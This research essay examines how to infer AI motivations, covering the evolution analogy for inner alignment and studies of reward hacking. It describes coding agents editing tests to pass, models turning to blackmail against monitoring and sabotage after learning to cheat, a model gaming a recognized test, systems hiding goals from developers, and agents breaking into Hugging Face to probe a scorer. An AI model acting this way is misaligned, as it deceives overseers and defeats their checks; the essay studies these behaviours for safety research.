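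The researchers then added a short description of the player's attitude to risk. The predator caught copies described as cautious on about 15 percent of trials and copies described as bold on 58 percent. The model and the payoffs were the same in both cases, so knowing both would not have been enough to predict how much risk a copy would take.

When Okada and colleagues paired players with different attitudes to risk, both people and copies moved toward their partner's choices. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the copies showed no detectable response to it. Different processes had produced similar overall behavior, though one model is not enough to tell how common this is.

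The closest parallel to overstaying comes from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026). In one of its tasks, players fill nets and can keep their current goal or switch to a better one. People persist long after they should switch. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other language models were much more or much less so. When GPT-5 switched, it picked the best option as efficiently as people did, but it kept its goals longer than people did and filled fewer nets on average.

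In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) treated memory as a patchy habitat. They asked five small language models to list as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named several animals of one kind, such as sea animals, before switching to another. For four of the models, the researchers used a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is closest to producing. A model was more likely to switch when fewer unnamed animals of the current kind were among the 25 strongest candidates.

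The researchers could also make switching more or less frequent by altering the internal activity directly, which is evidence that this activity helps cause the switches. But they didn't calculate when a model ought to switch, so we can't tell from their results how close the models were to an optimum.

### What the agents might be pursuing

Some of these results could be read as evidence of what an agent wants. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language models in a simulated world where they could gather energy and reproduce. The models reproduced without being told to, which the paper takes as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives." But they had learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of living things reproducing, so they may have been continuing a familiar pattern. The models also gathered two to three times as much energy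 when the researchers gave them positions as coordinates. A model that gathered little energy could therefore have had trouble reading its surroundings rather than little motivation to gather it.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate a model's preferences from other causes of its choices in a game. It estimates the preferences together with how heavily the model discounts future rewards, how far ahead it plans, how often it repeats itself and how often it chooses without regard to value. Without some assumption about each of these other causes, a researcher could mistake shortsighted planning for a preference.

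The patch-leaving experiments raise the same problem, even though the reward is known exactly. Wispinski and colleagues looked inside one agent and found memory units whose activity rose during a visit, and rose faster on visits that ended early. Earlier recordings from monkeys' brains had shown the same pattern. When patches were farther apart, activity had further to rise in both the monkeys and the agent, but it rose more slowly only in the monkeys. These findings help explain how the agent times its departures, but they don't show what outcome, if any, it is trying to bring about.

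In both patch-leaving experiments, a patch's color always matched its reward, so an agent that pursued reward, one that stayed where it was bright, and one that left at a particular shade could all have behaved the same way. Researchers could tell them apart by letting a patch darken while its reward stayed high, or by keeping it white while the reward ran out.

Neither group tested whether an agent would keep pursuing the same outcome under new conditions. Wispinski and colleagues' test distances all fell within the training range, and Fonseca and colleagues reused the training maps. An agent trained with heavy discounting might be impatient in general, or might only have learned to stay longer in patches. Offering it the blue jays' choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later would help show which is true.

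## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI systems

The patch-leaving experiments left open what, if anything, the agents wanted. Some AI researchers look to human evolution for a clue about more capable systems, because it produced intelligent beings whose goals we know something about. Their argument has three steps:

1. Evolution selected humans for *inclusive fitness*, which is fitness counted so as to include effects on relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.
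2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. People who use contraception, for example, knowingly have fewer children than they could.
3. Training an AI system on an objective therefore need not produce a system that pursues that objective.

One clear case is enough to show that something can happen, so the third step is hard to deny if the first two are right. But people often use the argument to support a stronger claim, that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals their developers would never have chosen. The argument supports that claim only if whatever caused the mismatch in humans is also present in AI training.

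### Origins of the argument

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument a technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for a policy that scores well, and they asked what would happen if that policy also searched, by comparing possible actions against a goal of its own. They called such a system a *mesa-optimizer* and gave human brains as an example from nature. A plant mostly carries out responses that selection favored, while people make plans, usually for ends other than inclusive fitness. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of matching a learned goal to the training objective *inner alignment*.

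Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave evolution a central place in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online material, discusses why squirrels store nuts. A squirrel that wanted to pass on its genes could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. But it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters before such a brain evolved. Selection could produce an instinct to hoard much more easily.

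Humans inherited drives of this kind too, such as a liking for sweet food, and kept them after learning about nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from *gradient descent*, the usual training method. It repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers, or *parameters*, in the direction that improves its score, and they think it will build in whatever drives most easily raise that score. A more capable system could then find new ways to satisfy those drives, as people did by inventing junk food, and the drives would no longer serve the training objective.

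### Whether evolution selects for fitness

Kaj Sotala challenges the first step in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not what selection aims at. His example is a breeder who likes light-colored moths. In this simplified case, one gene determines color, and the breeder lets all of the lightest moths breed but only some of the others:

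| | Two light copies of the gene | One light, one dark | Two dark copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths in the population | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| Moths that breed | 36 | 36 | 8 |

Suppose each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene. The 120 light copies in the original population leave 5,400 copies, and the 80 dark ones leave 2,600, so the fitnesses of the two variants are 45 and 32.5. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, since whichever color the breeder preferred would have had the higher fitness.

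Sotala thinks the same is true in nature. Selection favored dark peppered moths when soot blackened English cities and light ones when the air cleared. It also favored particular traits in humans, such as caring about their children, and people still have those traits. An AI system trained to care about people might keep that trait even more reliably, because its developers would not keep changing what they selected for.

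A commenter called leogao replied that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two cases. The breeder makes a color successful by picking it, whereas in nature a color spreads because moths of that color survive and reproduce better. The reason for favoring a color stayed the same even when the favored color changed. AI training can work this way too. A Go program that practices against copies of itself is always rewarded for winning, but a trick that wins at first may lose later.

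*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from early 2026, raises the simpler objection that evolution has no goals. One reader replied that gradient descent has none either, so the comparison doesn't depend on evolution having goals.

The moth example still shows that selection works on the traits a population already has. No early human had a concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favor wanting it. The hopeful part of the comparison is weaker, because a breeder can see a moth's color but developers can't see whether an AI system cares about people. They have to reward behavior that looks caring, and a system might behave that way for some other reason.

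### Whether humans pursue fitness

In *A lot of people want kids*, also part of the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay the banks. Birth rates are also falling, and most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children.

Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies without years of care. People also limited their families long before modern contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put children to work. Wanting things besides children is therefore not new. In a 2022 study, 78 percent of people either had children or wanted them.

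But small families can increase fitness when resources are short, as Lack argued for birds. A forager who can carry only one small child might lose both by trying to raise two. This doesn't explain small families in rich countries, where nearly every child survives. As leogao argued, people there have the same drives as their ancestors, but those drives now lead them to have far fewer descendants than they could.

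Sotala agreed that a drive can persist after its effects have changed, so an AI system that pursues a goal in one setting may not serve that goal in another. But he rejected the claim that human behavior no longer resembles what evolution selected for, because most people still want children and work hard to raise them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, preventing disease without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection favors inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them, so these parents would still be passing on what selection favors. This objection depends on whether grandchildren would inherit the traits through the new molecules,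 which the thought experiment doesn't specify. Sperm banks are a better example because donors pass on ordinary DNA.

The "sharp left turn" in the title of Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general but its good behavior fails to carry over. Cannell argues that humans went through such a leap in ability and still became more than 10,000 times as successful, in evolutionary terms, as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of other clever species that had died out.

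Critics replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whatever happens to the size of the population. A commenter called TekhneMakre argued that a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone would spread, much as hawks do in the hawk-dove game. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, so such a gene could lose in the long run. His critics thought selection within populations was far more powerful.

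The size of the human population is better evidence about how much harm a mismatch does. Humans have so far left enormous numbers of descendants, even though few people try to have as many as possible. But humans are the only species we know of that developed advanced technology, and if we had died out early, nobody would be here to discuss it. Our survival is therefore weak evidence about how often such species survive.

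### Whether training is enough like evolution

Quintin Pope accepts that people don't pursue inclusive fitness but denies that this is evidence about AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he notes that evolution changes genes, and genes build a brain that then does its own learning. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the gene pool only slightly. Selection does not correct a brain when it learns something that reduces fitness.

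AI developers directly train the network they will use. In Pope's view, an ancient forager and a modern office worker are more like two networks trained on different data than like one network before and after release. The difference in their behavior therefore doesn't show how a trained system will act in new surroundings.

Pope compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that by this standard we would have to discard most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism is rarely the same. A rejoinder restated the example's purpose, which was to show that similar-looking situations can have completely different causes.

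An imperfect match can still be informative, but Pope is right to ask whether the cause carries over to AI, and in part it does. Selection shaped human genes in one environment, but they now build brains in another, where some of the traits they specify, such as the liking for sweetness, have new effects. An AI system that came out of training with fixed drives could go wrong in the same way. We can't judge from the human case how likely that is, because most of what people want also depends on what they learn.

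The right comparison may also depend on how people use the system. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution and human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a trained model learns from the text it is given. A system that keeps learning this way after training would be more like a brain built by genes than Pope's comparison suggests.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses the relation between genes and brains as a model for AI alignment. Genes can't see or plan, but they build brains that can. Because genes influence what an animal finds rewarding, its brain mostly does things that help them spread.

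David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the process in 1991. Each creature had one network that rated situations as good or bad and another that learned to choose actions leading to good ratings. The creature's genes fixed the rating network, and the simulated world supplied no other rewards. A creature whose genes made it rate approaching predators as good could therefore get better at running toward them. Over many generations, selection left creatures whose ratings suited their world.

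Miller finds this more worrying than reassuring. Animals evolved workable rewards only after more than 500 million years and an immense number of deaths. They also evolved many separate drives, as the adaptation-executer view holds. He thinks a brain that aimed directly at fitness would do worse, partly because other animals could exploit the cues it relied on.

His comparison probably overstates how often evolution failed. He counts extinctions as failures of alignment, but species also die out because the climate changes or new competitors arrive. Developers also have an advantage over genes, because they can discard a system that behaves badly and change what they reward, as long as they notice the problem and remain in control.

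### How the differences affect the argument

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection but argues that the lesson still holds, because fitness does not appear anywhere in human motivation. However, several of the differences are relevant to why humans did not evolve to be motivated by fitness.

Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of billions of parameters would affect the score. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that gradient descent should therefore be much better than natural selection at removing unwanted behavior. That is plausible for behavior that lowers the score. But if a system that wants to help users and one that wants their approval would act identically throughout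 training, they would get the same score, so even a method that responds precisely to the score couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Evolution also has to work through a small genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, and selection can affect the brain only through how those letters guide its growth. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably specify a goal as abstract as spreading one's genes. If so, evolution's failure to produce that goal is very weak evidence about training that adjusts a neural network directly.

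Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but genes had no room for complete instructions on how to fake friendship, so real friendship was a simple way to produce the right behavior. A large network has room for a huge number of patterns for seeming friendly, so gradient descent may have less need to produce real friendliness. The two conclusions are compatible, because the extra room could let training instill a goal that genes could never specify, but could also let a network imitate that goal without having it.

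The starting point also differs. The ancestors of squirrels had no concept of winter, but a language model has usually learned from a vast amount of human writing before developers train it with rewards, so it may already have a good idea of what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of the squirrel's instinct therefore doesn't transfer directly to language models. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* treats this prior knowledge as a reason for hope, but concedes that understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this gap, pointing out that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. Finding out whether training connects a model's concepts to its motivations will take experiments on the models themselves.

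Finally, AI systems have designers, who choose the training text, tasks and rewards and can pause training to test the system. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* therefore compares training to breeding dogs from wolves. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The breeds that do were mostly bred for aggression.

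Even this comparison is only partly comforting. The essay imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with ideal owners who play with them more. A trait that seems like devotion in an ordinary dog could be dangerous in one that powerful, and breeders would have had no reason to select against it.

By 2026, some participants in the debate wanted to drop the analogy altogether. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on it to estimating the casualties of a war already under way from the average of past wars. According to the essay, direct evidence about trained AI systems, even if poor, should now count for much more than evolution, which supports only the weakest conclusion, that a process selecting for one thing can produce a being with other goals.

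One reader replied that evolution was only an example of a more general point. We can know that a system scored well in training without knowing how it did so, and then we can't be confident about how it will behave elsewhere. This version of the argument avoids the disputes about contraception and genomes. It gives developers a reason to investigate, but no reason to think that a bad goal is more likely than a good one.

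### Whether AI systems will themselves evolve

In a separate argument, Dan Hendrycks claimed in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, and is not just an analogy for training. He started from the three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin listed in 1970: variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because developers build many systems, copy some more than others and base new ones on old ones. Natural selection usually favors selfishness, so he expected competition between companies and between countries to favor systems that deceive people and seek power.

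In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Which traits evolve depends on what does the selecting, so we can't predict from those conditions alone whether AI systems will become selfish.

On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. AI development also differs from typical natural selection because developers borrow ideas from competing systems and redesign large parts at once. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want lethal AI systems.

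Competition could still lead companies to build systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because customers and regulators demanded it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and even its developers understand its inner workings poorly.

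The comparison with flying works best for failures that people can see, such as plane crashes. A customer may never learn that an AI system was deceptive. Darwin used the term *unconscious selection* for cases where people change a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they like best. Developers who keep the models that users rate most highly could favor flattery in the same way.

Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that realizes how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. But a system could have reason to hide any goal that its developers would remove, because it can't pursue a goal it no longer has. Their paper sets aside, as out of scope, the general argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. Their reply therefore weakens the case that natural selection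 will make AI systems selfish, but it doesn't rule out that these systems will become deceptive for other reasons.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems begin copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power and money. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and over many generations natural selection could favor those that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. Even so, Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to natural selection.

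## What the biological debate implies for inferring AI motivations

The methods biologists use to test claims of optimality are more helpful for inferring AI motivations than the history of human evolution, which can't show developers what a particular system is trying to do. The methods help because one common prediction, that training by reward will produce systems that seek reward, is itself an optimality hypothesis. The reasoning is that training favors policies that score well, and a system that works out what will score well and then does it should succeed at almost any task.

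A biologist would examine the hypothesis that an AI system seeks reward as they would examine a model of a foraging bird. The training signal corresponds to the currency, and it may reward something other than what the developers intended. The strategy set contains only the behaviors the system tried during training. Earlier training and luck also affect the result, as ancestry and drift do in animals. Even if the system behaved exactly as a reward-seeker would, a different motivation or a simple habit might explain its behavior.

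### A coding agent that alters its tests

Suppose developers train an agent to repair faulty programs and reward it when a program passes a set of tests. Sometimes the agent leaves the program as it is and edits the tests so that they pass. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting reward in a way that the developers did not intend. It has at least four possible explanations:

- The agent seeks reward. It predicts what will score well and does that.
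- The agent seeks passing tests, whether or not they affect its score.
- The agent is repeating a habit from its earlier data, such as code in which programmers changed a failing test instead of fixing the program.
- The edits are a by-product. Training has made the agent get rid of error messages in general, and a failing test produces one.

All four lead to the same edits during training, so more examples of the same kind won't separate them. They make different predictions when the setting changes:

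| Explanation | Altering tests now lowers the score, and the agent knows it | Altering tests still raises the score, but they look unlike any in its earlier data | A warning appears that affects neither the tests nor the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks reward | Stops | Alters them | Ignores it |
| It seeks passing tests | Continues | Alters them | Ignores it |
| It has a habit from its data | Continues | Leaves them alone | Ignores it |
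| It gets rid of error messages | Continues | Alters them | Suppresses it |

Each of these predictions assumes an agent with a single tendency, but a real agent could have several at once. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, mention another possible agent, one that wants to do what its developers want but concludes from its rewards that they want it to cheat. It would stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this, even if cheating still scored well.

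### What the reward favors

Training rewards whatever the *grader* (the automated process that scores the agent's work) scores highly, even when the grader is mistaken and even though developers may think of the objective as solving the tasks. Suppose 10 percent of the tasks have faulty tests that reject a correct program. An agent that always writes correct programs will pass 90 percent of the time if it never touches the tests, and every time if it also alters the faulty ones. The agent that the developers want is therefore not the one with the highest reward.

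The developers might add a penalty. Suppose that passing earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and the developers detect an altered test with probability *c*, in which case the agent loses *k* points. Altering a faulty test then earns (1 − *c*) − *kc* on average, which is more than 0 when

*c* < 1/(1 + *k*).

If the agent loses 1 point, the developers have to catch more than half of the altered tests for honesty to earn more reward. If it loses 4, they have to catch more than a fifth. To predict the agent's behavior from the reward, we therefore have to know how often the developers detect cheating, just as a biologist has to know how much raising a large brood harms the parents.

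Mallen and Shlegeris analyze a coding agent whose reward combines the tests it passes with a score from a *reward model*, a network that rates its work. They conclude that if the reward is flawed, training favors several other motivations equally, and all of them more strongly than the intended one. A reward-seeker would get the highest reward, and so would an agent with a suitable mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model. An agent with some long-term goal of its own could do equally well, because it would need to score well in training to have any influence later.

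### Which behaviors training tries

Training can't reward a trick that the agent never tries. If an agent would try a certain trick once in a million attempts, and its training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90 percent chance that it never tries the trick. If earlier training had raised the rate to one in 10,000, the agent would try the trick about ten times, and each success would make it more common. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without finding hacks that would have raised their reward, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned from human text.

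In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) show how much earlier training can matter. They trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into it. The instructions hinted at these tricks, but in some training runs the model never learned to use them. They then repeated the experiment with a model already trained on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking favorably, and it learned to cheat within 10 to 15 training steps in nearly every run.

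The reward was the same in both versions, but the documents taught the model more about the tricks and made it view them more favorably. Similarly, the supply of mutations affects what evolves. For most cases of reward hacking, researchers don't know how much the model's earlier training contributed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that several well-known studies leave open whether the hacking came from training by reward or was already latent in the model.

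The order of training might matter too. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that tries a hack early on, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would later have scored well. They argue that this is plausible but don't test it. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on the same tasks in different orders.

### Agents that went to the wrong place

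Even when the reward contains no errors, it may not determine what an agent pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it gets reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

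In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent's abilities carry over to a new setting, but it acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward. The agent in CoinRun could have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end, and the training levels didn't distinguish between the two. Further tests suggested that it was heading right.

In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent now seemed to seek keys for their own sake rather than as a means to reward.

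When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. So developers can sometimes fix a mistaken goal by adding training situations where pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal.

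These agents were small networks that learned from screen images and were never trained on text. They show that a correct reward is not enough to produce the intended goal, but they provide little evidence about how often language models will learn the wrong goal.

### Whether strong training produces reward-seekers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption that systems trained by reward will come to want it. He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza, for example, would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner thought training was unlikely to produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded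 behavior. If those processes were directed at pizza, the agent should end up pursuing pizza.

Language models later turned out to cheat on programming tests fairly often. This doesn't show that they care about reward, since an agent could alter a test only because it wants the test to pass.

Turner came to think reward-seeking was more likely than he had believed. His original argument assumed that an agent would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. But language models learn about reward from text before reward is used to train them, and that training can then strengthen whatever thoughts they have about it. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer in his sense.

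The main argument on the other side is that reward-seeking can work across many kinds of tasks. An agent with a separate habit for each kind of task has no habit for a new kind. If it knows what would score well on the new task, training will strengthen its tendency to act on that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorizing each text.

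More varied training might not prevent this. Moving the coin made running to the right a worse policy than seeking the coin. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system which correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well however much the tasks vary. Training on more tasks therefore won't penalize the system for seeking reward unless it predicts wrongly.

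There are also good reasons to expect a mixture of habits. Developers may use only a few kinds of grader, so one habit for each could be enough. Following a habit is also faster than working out what the grader rewards every time. And training usually stops well before a system's behavior is optimal, so a motivation that earns slightly less reward can survive, much as natural selection may not eliminate a behavior that gets an animal slightly less food.

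The disagreement resembles the one about whether animals have a few flexible goals or many specialized responses. The answer depends partly on how varied the training is and how much the system knows about its grader, so it could differ between systems or within one. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that seemed to care about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation.

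Whether a system cheats to get reward or only out of habit matters most for predicting what a more capable system would do in a new situation. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen argues that a capable reward-seeker would have reason to find new ways of getting reward. A system that cheats only out of habits suited to its training tasks is less likely to pursue them.

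### The same cheating with different effects

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in programming tasks from the company's production training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging AI safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not begin to misbehave elsewhere.

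Jose and Stastny found the same pattern with their incorrect tests. They scored each model on ten measures of misbehavior, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Without the added instructions, models that had learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher scores are worse. With the instructions, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in another replication, so the effect may depend on the model or on details of the training.

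The wider misbehavior looks like a by-product, since nothing in the training rewarded blackmail. The model had probably learned from human writing that cheating goes along with other bad behavior, so training it to cheat also made it misbehave in other ways. When the instructions permit the trick, using it no longer signals bad character. If this is right, someone who knew only the reward and how often the model cheated could not have predicted its behavior in other settings.

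Jose and Stastny also tried to break the association in advance by training a model on the 56,000 documents, which presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model then described reward hacking favorably and kept defending it in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had not trained on the documents. Its favorable descriptions of reward hacking were therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it.

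### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct way to test for reward-seeking is to change which behavior a system thinks will get reward. Adams and Dickinson did something similar when they made a food unpleasant and tested whether rats still pressed a lever for it.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training by reward, none of which had received safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences.

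Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a programming task. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that cared only about finishing the task should have broken its promise about equally often in both cases. One that followed the company's leaders should have broken it more often when the leaders wanted the task finished (the second column), but the late version broke it less often then. A separate test, in which the models could falsify a report, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

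Earlier in the same study, the researchers used programming style choices unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, company leaders and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others, the results changed much less. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to whatever the documents described.

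They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained until they learned to edit test files. They measured how much each model's way of building lists in code shifted toward the grader's supposed preference. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the shift was 33 percentage points before the model learned to edit tests and 86 afterward. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model build lists to suit a grader, so the result is good evidence that this model had learned something more general.

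In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. Evidently, two models can learn the same cheating but differ greatly in how much they respond to a grader. But the documents described OpenAI's grader, so they may have had less effect on a model from another company.

These results don't establish that any of the models want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect its behavior, so their definition also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence of growth during training comes from a single training run. The documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Jose and Stastny's, for instance, made their model behave worse on one test before it learned to cheat.

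In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits reward-seeking, but agents that wanted only to pass the test would have had the same reason to study the scorer.

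### Where AI researchers have an advantage

Biologists can rarely repeat the evolution of anything larger than a microbe, but AI researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and restart from any of them. They can change one factor at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the position of the coin. They can also repeat a run with a different *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training, to find out how much of the result is due to chance.

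Five training runs that start from the same language model are less independent than they look, like five species that inherited a trait from one ancestor. They show how much results vary between runs from that starting point, but a model with different earlier training might turn out differently. Repeating the training of the largest models is also very expensive.

Developers can set up choices an animal would never face. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests," in which developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that cares only about reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to change it, while one that wants to keep its influence after training should refuse.

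Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for its system card (a safety report) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and a reader quotes the results in the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026), a summary of work by Højmark and colleagues. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with being graded, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. They saw no serious increase in misbehavior. Making the training tasks look more like ordinary use also changed some of these habits, but it reduced the model's awareness of the grader modestly at most. Awareness of the grader was therefore one cause of the habits but not the only one.

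Biologists have one advantage over AI researchers, because a great tit doesn't know what an experiment is for. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between a grader and a user in a model's instructions, some models recognized it as a test. One sided with the user because it expected that choice to score well, so the test failed to detect its reward-seeking. Partly for this reason, the researchers instead changed the models' beliefs through training. They are unsure whether this method will keep working, because more capable models may notice a planted belief and hide how they would otherwise have acted on it.
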